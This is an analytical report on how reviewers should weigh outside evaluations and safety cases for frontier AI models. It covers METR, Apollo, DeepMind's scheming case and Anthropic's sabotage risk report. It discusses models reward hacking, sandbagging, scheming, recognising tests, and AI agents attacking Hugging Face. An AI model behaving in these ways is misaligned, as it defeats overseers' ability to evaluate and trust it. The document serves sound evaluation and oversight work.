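*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the circumstances around a test, whereas STREAM concentrates on the test itself. An audit card records who did the evaluation, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It also gives the evaluation's justifications, assumptions and limitations, and it should state when the findings expire, such as after substantial further training.

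Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 0 to 2 on each of these points. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was evaluated and 1.15 for describing how, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Eight of the 20 mentioned no assumptions. The scores measure only disclosure, so an evaluator that admitted having no outside review, and explained why, would get full marks on that point. A reviewer with a typical report could therefore check its method to some extent but would have to ask the evaluator how much access it had.

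### Matching the test to the type of claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three types of claim and recommends a different test for each, a distinction that neither checklist makes as clearly. The tests differ mainly in their harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory.

| Claim | Recommended test | What the result can't show alone |
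|---|---|---|
| The model can do this at its best | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget | Whether it beats a model that testers pushed less hard |
| Model A is better than Model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with shared or standard harnesses | The most that either model can do |
| The safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack by a stated type of attacker, with a stated budget | Whether they withstand attackers with more resources |

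SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a good example of a report that makes its type clear. SecureBio says near the start that OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the test, so nobody should mistake the report for a test of the filters.

A claim that a new model is "no more capable than its predecessor" needs results from a test run on both models under the same conditions. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.6 August Update* that scores from earlier system cards generally aren't directly comparable with its latest scores, because its datasets, graders and policies change.

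The budget can change a result as much as the model does. OpenAI cites a cyber evaluation in which AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the cost per success, which would help with the Firm J example. At a 5.8% success rate and $2 an attempt, a user would need about 17 attempts on average and spend roughly $34, which wouldn't deter many people.

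OpenAI also wants evaluators to report how they checked for problems that distort scores. These include faulty questions, answers the model saw in training, refusals, deliberate underperformance, and reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. By contrast, when Anthropic improved its detection of unintended solutions on a web search test, Claude Opus 4.6's best single-agent score fell only from 83.97% to 83.73%. A reviewer can't guess the size of the correction, so the evaluator has to report it.

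Most of this advice would make a model look more capable in tests, which is evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI wrote it to make its own products look good. The exception is the warning that too large a budget could make a weakness in the safeguards look more likely or more severe than it is. The warning is fair, but developers will be tempted to use it against unwelcome findings. If a developer dismisses an attack as unrealistic, the reviewer should ask what budget the developer had considered realistic before the test.

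### Reviewing a whole argument

Even if every citation is accurate, the argument connecting them can fail. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) checked both the citations and the argument in a public safety case by Google DeepMind. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total.

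The case concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind supported this claim with published literature and its own threat modelling, then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

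The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and examining safety cases. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The reviewers laid the case out in CAE notation and looked for two things that authors often skip: a reason the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one, and an argument that each piece of evidence supports its claim. They recorded each specific doubt as a defeater. If the developer can't answer a defeater, it has to assess the remaining risk and explain why that risk is acceptable.

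Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would just follow the group. Together, these notes contained many of the problems that the team later worked out in detail. Two reviewers then each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters and criticised the other's list. The team also read the cited literature, weighed the test results and wrote "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case hasn't justified its conclusion. When the team went back to the first notes at the end, it found a few significant doubts that nobody had followed up. Any reviewer could keep such notes with almost no effort.

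#### Unclear claims

DeepMind's headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text was about harm through scheming, and the abstract used the softer "almost certainly incapable". DeepMind didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. DeepMind also didn't make clear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. This matters because evidence that is good enough for use within Google DeepMind could be far too weak for use across Google.

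#### Citations that supported less than the claim

DeepMind claimed that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, labelled its evidence "expert consensus", and cited two works. The reviewers read both. A 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra supports the view that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness, but doesn't determine how much. A 2024 paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann also discusses alignment failures that require no situational awareness, which DeepMind's case didn't mention. Three other papers that DeepMind cited on the level and type of awareness required were mostly about measuring it or only partly supported the threshold. The reviewers concluded that this literature showed at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety, and didn't establish the minimum level that DeepMind's case needed.

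The cited papers were easy to identify and obtain, so a reviewer who checked only the references would have passed them. Someone had to read the papers with the exact claim in mind to find the problem.

Another label overstated the evidence behind it. DeepMind's diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" in support of the claim that people under default oversight can't cause severe harm, but the reviewers found no formal threat model, worked example or case study. The closest thing was a short paragraph arguing that, because oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. This analogy may be reasonable, but it isn't threat modelling. Reviewers should ask to see the document whenever a label in a safety case seems to name one.

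The reviewers' own counterexamples also need checking. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and to a trading error at Knight Capital in 2012 that cost more than $460 million. Neither involved any stealth. But Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the threshold for severe harm. They also put the UK's losses from CrowdStrike at an estimated "$2 billion or more", citing a news report whose headline gives "up to £2.3bn", so they treated an upper estimate as something like a minimum. The outage was probably severe by their definition anyway. DeepMind could also reply that it meant its claim to be about deliberate sabotage, but then it should have worded the claim that way.

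#### Moderate and weak support

The reviewers asked whether each test result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, suppose a model that lacks an ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model that has it still fails 60% of the time because the test is awkward. A failure is then only about 1.6 times as likely if the ability is missing. Someone who started at even odds should now be about 61% confident that the ability is missing, which is far too low to conclude that the model cannot do the task.

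The reviewers didn't publish numbers like these, because any figures would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They used verbal grades instead.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model does poorly on DeepMind's tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

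Support weakened as the claim moved from the test to real use. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests were versions of the same exercise, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. The two people who weighed the evidence found that doing so helped them think about it, but they didn't find the grades themselves directly useful. A reviewer with less time could probably skip the grading and ask only what else might explain each result.

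In one counter-case, the reviewers argued that systems able to cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that testing a system from the outside can't establish this alone. By the formula for zero successes, a bound of one in a billion would take about three billion independent attempts without a failure, all under realistic conditions. Developers will reasonably object that nobody holds AI models to this standard today, but in doing so they also concede that the tests need support from other kinds of evidence.

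#### How much weight the review deserves

Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the headline claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Some of the documents they found missing may exist inside the company. METR worked much more closely with Anthropic on its risk reports. Closer contact with DeepMind would have let Barrett and colleagues ask for missing material early or reject the case before spending months on it.

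It is also unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide on a release. The company cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but later described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, but if the case was a research exercise, its weak support for the deployment claim matters much less. A developer can prevent this confusion by stating at the top of a safety case which decision it is for.

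DeepMind had identified many of the defeaters itself, and the reviewers praised how openly it set out its argument. One of the paper's authors also helped to create Assurance 2.0, so the paper's favourable view of the method isn't independent. The findings about the citations don't depend on the method, though, because anyone can check them by reading the cited papers.

### When an evaluator has no result

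Developers can easily cite an outside evaluation as support for a safety case even when it produced no usable result. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a LessWrong post, reports that Apollo Research got no meaningful results on Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was too aware of being evaluated. The post criticizes the system card for treating this as a procedural footnote. A reviewer should take the wording from section 6.2.7 of the system card, which covers Apollo's testing, because a critic's summary can omit qualifications just as a developer's can.

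Anthropic did address the wider problem in the card. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi quotes the company's report that the model talked about being tested less than its predecessor did. Anthropic adds that internal and external analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Zvi agrees with Anthropic that this wasn't distorting the results much, at least so far.

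A missing result could do more damage in Anthropic's separate risk report on the same model. According to METR, that report's second main claim is that an assessment drawing partly on "external testing" found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Other outside bodies also tested the model, so the phrase may well be accurate. But if the LessWrong post is right, Apollo's work can't be part of that evidence. Being unable to run a valid test is different from running one and finding nothing, because with no valid attempts the upper bound on a success rate is 100%.

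Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, by contrast, did produce a result. The test was meant to show whether the model would deliberately underperform when a high score might block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, Apollo also found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected it was being tested, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. OpenAI reports both findings in its playbook. A safety case that cited only the correct answers would omit the reason to be cautious about them.

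When an evaluator has no result, the evidence register should say "attempted, no result", with the reason and the time spent, and the claim should stay at "not established" unless other evidence supports it. The reason can also be a defeater for other evidence. If a model recognised Apollo's tests, it may have recognised the developer's own behavioural tests too. A safety case could respond by citing the experiments in Anthropic's card that suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated. The reviewer would then have to check whether those experiments covered the same behaviours as the tests in doubt.

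## Finding out whose word the report rests on and what is withheld

An outside evaluator can run a valid test and get a clear result, but still depend on the developer for part of its conclusion. Suppose the developer tells Firm H that nobody trained Model M to underperform in tests, and Firm H assumes this is true. The developer's safety case then cites Firm H's report as independent evidence that the model is safe. This is circular reliance, because the report rests partly on the developer's own statement.

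The loop is easy to miss because its two halves are in documents by different organisations. A reviewer who reads only the findings won't see it. It would show up in the evaluator's assumptions, if the evaluator wrote them down.

### A report that lists its assurances

METR writes down its assumptions more fully than most evaluators. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results for GPT-5 weren't misleading. METR sent OpenAI a checklist again when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and this time published a table of its main assumptions beside a summary of OpenAI's answers. This report adds the last column below, which suggests what a reviewer with enough access could look at.

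| METR assumed that | OpenAI's answer, in short | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to mislead the evaluation | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Training records |
| The model isn't suddenly much better at underperforming or tampering | Its abilities fit the trend in training compute, and its reasoning should be no harder to monitor than METR would assume | Compute records and earlier test results |
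| METR's results agree with what OpenAI knows | OpenAI knows of nothing that directly contradicts them, and has shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI's internal test results |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy chances for sabotage inside OpenAI | OpenAI doesn't rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and some human oversees any security-critical work | Permissions and usage logs |
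| METR's forecast uses reasonable inputs | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | The information itself |

METR adds that it did not independently verify these statements and assumed they were true.

Some of the report doesn't depend on OpenAI's assurances. METR ran its own tests and estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 42 minutes (with a 95% range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours). The assurances matter when the report goes from the model's score to the claim that the model can't do much better. For example, METR looked through 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign that it was planning to underperform. That is decent evidence, but it would be much weaker if somebody had trained the model to hide such plans. So a reviewer shouldn't count the transcripts and OpenAI's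 first assurance as two separate reasons for confidence. METR called its evidence on this point weak.

The forecast has a milder form of the same problem. METR projected that OpenAI's models could reach a horizon of at most about 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. This allowed for OpenAI already using a similarly capable model internally 60 days before the release. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything, and later received confidential information that made it more comfortable with its final ceiling of 20 hours. A reader can redo the projection with 60 days or 120, but can't find out which is closer to the truth.

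None of this is a reason to dismiss the report. Only the developer knows some of these facts, and asking for them in writing is better than silently assuming them. A written answer also gives a later investigator something to compare with the training records. It would be a mistake for a safety case to quote METR's low-risk conclusion and leave out the table. Adding a "Rests on" field to the evidence register can prevent this by listing each assurance, who gave it and whether anyone has checked it.

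### What circular reliance costs

A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of the effect. Suppose a reviewer is 70% confident that Model M can't give serious help with a biological weapon. If that claim is true, Firm H has a 95% chance of writing a reassuring report. If it is false, Firm H still has a 20% chance of writing one, because its specialists might miss the problem. After a reassuring report, the reviewer's confidence should be:

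(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 92%

Now suppose that, in half the cases where the claim is false, the developer has made a mistake about its own model and Firm H repeats it. The developer might sincerely believe, for example, that nothing in training taught the model to underperform. In those cases Firm H is certain to write a reassuring report. In the other half it keeps its 20% chance of missing the problem. Its overall chance of false reassurance is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60, and the result is:

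(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 79%

The reviewer's remaining doubt is 21%, when it looked like 8%. Firm H could have written exactly the same report in both situations.

The same invented inputs give some less obvious results:

| Evidence | Chance of this evidence if the claim is false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One reassuring report, independent of the developer | 20% | 92% |
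| One reassuring report that may repeat the developer's error | 60% | 79% |
| The same report, after checks on the developer's statement cut the risk of a shared error from a half to a tenth | 28% | 89% |
| Two reassuring reports, fully independent | 4% | 98% |
| Two reassuring reports that rest on the same statement | 52% | 80% |

A second evaluator that accepts the same statement from the developer adds almost nothing, while checking the statement adds ten percentage points and might take one person an afternoon with the training logs. A developer that wants to strengthen its case should probably give the first evaluator access to those logs before hiring a second.

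Circular reliance weakens a worrying report much less than a reassuring one. In this example, a worrying report from Firm H would still lower the reviewer's confidence from 70% to about 23%, because the developer's mistake can only make the report more reassuring.

Nobody knows the real figure for "half the cases", so these percentages don't belong in a safety case. They are more useful for deciding what to check first. The reviewer can ask, for each assurance, how likely the evaluator would have been to notice if it were false.

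### Five questions about the evaluator

Developers can influence an outside report in more ways than by supplying facts for it. A reviewer should put these questions to the evaluator, since the developer's answers would only extend the loop:

1. What could you see and use, for how long, and what did you ask for and not get?
2. Who paid you, in money or in kind, and could the payment depend on what you found?
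3. What other business do you or your owners have with the developer?
4. Who chose what you would examine, and what did the developer turn down?
5. Who could cut, delay or block your report, and would readers know if that had happened?

Access can be worse than a report's dates suggest. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took about two weeks, but on the ninth day OpenAI said that a bug might have affected the results so far and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. Two days later, METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the report. A reviewer can know that the main results came from the end of the period because METR disclosed all of this in an appendix.

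METR says that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This seems a much smaller conflict of interest than a fee, but it is still a conflict because a company can withdraw the access. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. The fund would break the financial link between a developer and its evaluator, but the industry as a whole would still be paying, so somebody outside it should choose who gets the money.

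A developer's choice of scope is harder to spot than its payments to an evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum lists methodological independence among the benefits of outside assessments, and evaluators often have it. OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended work in which teams apply their own methods to a particular capability. But OpenAI coordinated which areas those teams would cover for GPT-5, from wet-lab planning to offensive hacking. An evaluator can be completely free to choose its methods and still test only an area where the developer expected no trouble.

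Evaluators narrow the scope too, often for good reasons. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can survive and spread without human help. It leaves out misuse and the model's alignment. METR had examined whether GPT-5 might sabotage work inside the lab, but it dropped that question for this report, partly because a convincing answer might need much closer collaboration with OpenAI. Because of these omissions, a safety case can't cite the report as a finding of low risk in general.

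A developer's right to block publication limits what a reader can infer from the absence of a finding. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as it had the one on GPT-5. METR says in a footnote that both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential material, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. For that reason, METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight that the public can rely on.

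The power to block reports matters most when there are several of them. Suppose each of three independent evaluators has the same chance as above of writing a reassuring report, 95% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The developer releases one reassuring report if there is one and blocks the rest. If the claim is false, at least one of the three will write a reassuring report about 49% of the time. A reader who sees that single report should then be about 83% confident, not 92%. The reader can calculate this only if someone has disclosed that there were three evaluators.

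### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company and can, in principle, check facts that other evaluators have to take on trust. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give such evaluators employee-like access. His pledge followed an attack in July by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Ten days later OpenAI published its terms for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the first priority was an independent review of the safety cases. Assessors would ask whether the evidence holds up and whether OpenAI's teams had followed the conditions of a case, which are the right questions. The terms also give developers time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. That is sensible for a security hole, but the assessor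 should date both the finding and the fix so that readers can tell which version of the system had the fault.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may get, depending on their needs: checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff. thezvi gives the details of each engagement:

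| Assessor | Subject | Terms that affect a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
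| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What goes on inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

As thezvi observes, the Goodfire engagement looks more like contract work than an audit. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation, not an outside check. thezvi also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A reviewer who asked the third question would want to know this, though the refusal, if anything, counts in Goodfire's favour.

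Apollo Research has published the clearest rules on what it may disclose. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them.

A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, which is a statement by the company that the information is correct. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can look for the gap in the logs. If it has no access to those logs, it can ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

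Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is probably the best part of the agreement, because it gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse. But a reader could learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something without learning what it was. The published terms also allow Apollo to report a refusal but don't require it to, so a report that mentions no refusals isn't evidence that there were none. Apollo could settle this in one sentence by stating how many attestations it requested and how many it received. The attestations are still OpenAI's word, so they belong in the "Rests on" field of the register with the other assurances.

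### Does the access match the pledge?

Many AI safety researchers say that OpenAI's new safety program doesn't do enough. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors really seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with something awkward to report would presumably hesitate to approach them.

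Mother Jones adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR proposed in October. The most serious objection for safety cases is thezvi's, that none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The September terms put something close to that first.

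OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that assessors have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

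The critics have their own interests too. Three of them are safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators. The parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the magazine discloses. However, the main facts don't depend on the critics' word, because Apollo itself published the restriction on conversations and OpenAI published the footnote about METR. Those terms allow less access than an employee has, but far more than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had, who got six days on site over three visits.

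### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic made a similar pledge at about the same time, but with a very different kind of partner. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's" to a team led by Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. The evaluators are to observe models during training, speak directly to employees and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and they can report incidents. The promised role is wider than anything in OpenAI's four agreements, and it includes the check on commitments that thezvi found missing there. But Anthropic also wrote that many details were still open, so for now a reviewer can compare OpenAI's actual terms only with Anthropic's intentions.

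Independence is the weaker side of the arrangement. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run. It also covers a public letter, signed on the day of the announcement by more than 100 AI researchers, which sets three minimum conditions for an embedded evaluator:

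- No frontier AI company owns or governs it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- It accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture seems to fail the second condition. It and Anthropic had already set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help companies adopt Anthropic's models, so a finding that those models were unsafe could hurt Accenture's own sales. Direct payment doesn't break the third condition unless the amount or the next contract depends on the result. That is hard to rule out when the relationship is long and valuable. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal isn't exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Having several clients would reduce Accenture's dependence on Anthropic while tying it more closely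 to the industry as a whole.

Anthropic was also talking to METR about METR doing part of the work with its own money. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Because the independence of both organisations is open to dispute, a safety case can state each evaluator's ties next to its findings so that readers can decide how much weight to give them.

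Auditors have no agreed standard to apply here. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the US and the UK. Two months after it came out, Anthropic wrote that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Until there are, readers learn very little from a citation to "an embedded evaluator", so the safety case has to state the terms of the evaluator's access and reporting.

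### Evidence the reader can't see

Some evidence, such as the transcripts of Model M's two successful tasks, has to stay secret however independent the evaluator is. The evaluator can handle this with controlled disclosure, which means giving different readers different amounts of detail and saying openly what each group is missing.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and the kind of use it represents, such as use by a typical user or a malicious expert. As AISI summarises the argument, evaluators should be as transparent as they can about intent and method, but withhold things like biological or cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks. Publishing these could help an attacker, and published test questions can also leak into the training of later models, which spoils the test.

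Under this rule, Firm H could publish the number of tasks, the scoring method, the time spent and the skills of its specialists, but would withhold the task descriptions and transcripts. A developer would have little excuse for hiding the number of attempts or the evaluator's request for more time, because neither would help anyone build a weapon.

Two proposed scales could describe hidden evidence more precisely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, writing with the EU Code in mind, propose three access levels. The first gives the evaluator black-box access (sending prompts and reading replies) and minimal information about the model. The second adds grey-box access (a partial view of the model's workings or a version with some safeguards off) and substantial information. The third gives white-box access, including the weights, and comprehensive information. The Code doesn't specify how much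 access is enough, so a shared scale would at least give a developer and the AI Office common terms for discussing it.

The AI Assurance Levels describe the audit as a whole, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system (AAL-1) to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception (AAL-4). The proposal defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. According to the proposal, even today's best outside assessments lack features that are normal in older industries.

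The two scales measure different things, and a case could usefully give both. An evaluator with white-box access for only two days has time to read almost none of the material. An auditor who stays for a year but takes the training records from the developer's own summary is still relying on the developer's word, which is the problem this section started with. A high level on either scale also doesn't mean that the result was good, because a label such as "Audited at AAL-2" describes how thorough the audit was and leaves out what it found.

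### What a public reader can infer

Members of the public will usually have only a reviewer's statement about the hidden part. Suppose the reviewer of Model M's confidential annex publishes this:

> I read annex C in full and compared its results with the raw logs. Nothing missing from the public version would change my view of the claim. The developer refused none of my requests and could not block this statement.

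A reader may infer that the annex exists, that someone outside the company has compared it with the logs, and that this person found nothing in the gaps that undermined the claim. The reader can't infer that the logs were genuine or complete, that the reviewer asked for the right things, or that another expert would agree. (METR's criteria for judging redactions, which come up in the next section, make a reviewer's opinion easier to interpret.)

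"An independent reviewer examined the full case and raised no concerns" sounds stronger than the first statement, but the reader doesn't know what the reviewer looked at, or whether a reviewer with concerns could have published them. This is why the last clause of the first statement matters more than it seems to. If the developer would have produced the same sentence whatever the reviewer found, a reader who was 70% confident before should still be 70% confident after reading it.

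A reviewer's record of public criticism is the best evidence that it could have published bad news. METR has publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk reports, which makes its approval of other parts more credible. If a reviewer has never published an unfavourable finding, a reader can't tell whether it found nothing unfavourable or wasn't free to publish what it found.

### Whether audits give false comfort

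Audits do harm when readers trust them too much. In the earlier example, someone who took Firm H's report for an independent one would be 92% confident when 79% was right, which is 13 points too high. Someone who ignored the report would stay at 70%, which is 9 points too low. With those numbers, a careless reader would be better off without the report. A board that releases models at 90% confidence and holds them back at 80% would release this one only because it mistook the report for an independent one.

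The public record partly supports this worry. Transformer complained that AISI's incomplete test of GPT-5.5's safeguards left readers with only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that the company had no duty to listen to AISI anyway. Even investigators with unusual access can struggle. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Another objection is political: voluntary audits on friendly terms make it easier to put off binding ones.

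The case for audits starts with AISI's discovery, after six hours of expert effort, of a universal jailbreak, one that works across different prohibited requests. OpenAI says it then fixed the problem. AISI couldn't check the fix, but skipping the test for that reason would have made nobody safer. Publishing all the evidence isn't a real alternative, because some of it is dangerous and most readers couldn't interpret it. Distrust also does harm, because people who can't tell which systems are trustworthy may refuse good ones as well as accept bad ones.

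The two sides disagree more about how readers use audit reports than about what audits find. Most of the false comfort comes from a missing list of assumptions or an unexplained scope, both of which an evaluator can easily add. A contract that keeps bad news from coming out is harder to fix. A reviewer who has time for only one of the five questions should therefore ask the last one and request the relevant contract clause.

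## The Claude Opus 4.6 risk report and its outside reviews

METR disclosed in both of its reviews of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic could have blocked their publication. METR was just as open about most of the rest of the process, so these documents are a fair test of how far an outsider can follow a real chain of references.

The risk report covers catastrophes that the model's own actions might help cause, but not those in which people deliberately misuse it. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

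### The documents and who could read them

Anthropic had promised a risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic explains that it didn't want to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities" to comply with its safety policy. It published the risk report on 10 February 2026, a few days after releasing the model, and METR officially began its review the next day. METR's opinion therefore can't have influenced the release, and a safety case shouldn't cite it as if it had.

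| Document | What it draws on | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| System card, February 2026 | Tests by Anthropic and outside testers | Anyone |
| Risk report, public version, 10 February | The system card and internal evidence | Anyone, apart from five redacted passages |
| Risk report, unredacted, 11 February | The same | Anthropic's technical staff, and METR under a confidentiality agreement |
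| Draft review by Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team | The risk report | METR and Anthropic staff |
| Anthropic's answers to METR's questions | Internal records and what staff knew | METR and the staff involved |
| Risk report, revised, 3 March | METR's draft review and the correspondence | METR and Anthropic staff |
| METR's two reviews, 12 March | The documents above and METR's own tests | Anyone |

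METR's two reviews have the same title, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). One covers the risk report's text of 11 February and the other covers the text of 3 March, so a citation needs the date of the reviewed text as well as the title.

The risk report cites the wrong section when it claims that certain limits on the model make ambitious harmful actions very difficult, given the safeguards "described in the Section 4". Section 4 covers the model's abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards are in section 5. METR copied the wrong section number into both reviews. The error did no harm, because a reader can find the right section in seconds. But a wrong page number in a confidential annex could also go unnoticed, and a public reader couldn't correct it.

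Some of METR's own evidence can't be checked either. Under the heading "Public evidence", METR lists preliminary results from several evaluations that it hadn't released. It used some of them to support a significant objection to the claim about the model's limits, although it had run the relevant test on Opus 4.5 but not yet on Opus 4.6. Reviewers should look for this kind of mismatch in a developer's case. METR's inference is reasonable, because a more capable successor will probably keep an ability that its predecessor had. The inference that a new model will behave well because the old one did is weaker, and METR criticised Anthropic for relying on it.

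### How METR reviewed the report

A small METR team discussed the report with Anthropic staff in a joint Slack channel and in comments on the shared document. The team asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, some of which took several messages to settle. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised risk report on 3 March. The next day METR submitted both reviews for Anthropic's approval.

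METR rated 15 claims: two conclusions, four general claims about the model, and nine claims about the "pathways" by which sabotage might lead to a catastrophe. It gave up to three ratings for each:

- **Adequacy of information:** whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, or left gaps that it could easily have filled.
- **Analytical rigour:** whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic was realistic about the strength of its evidence.
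- **Agreement:** whether METR thinks that evidence in the report "or from other sources" strongly supports the claim.

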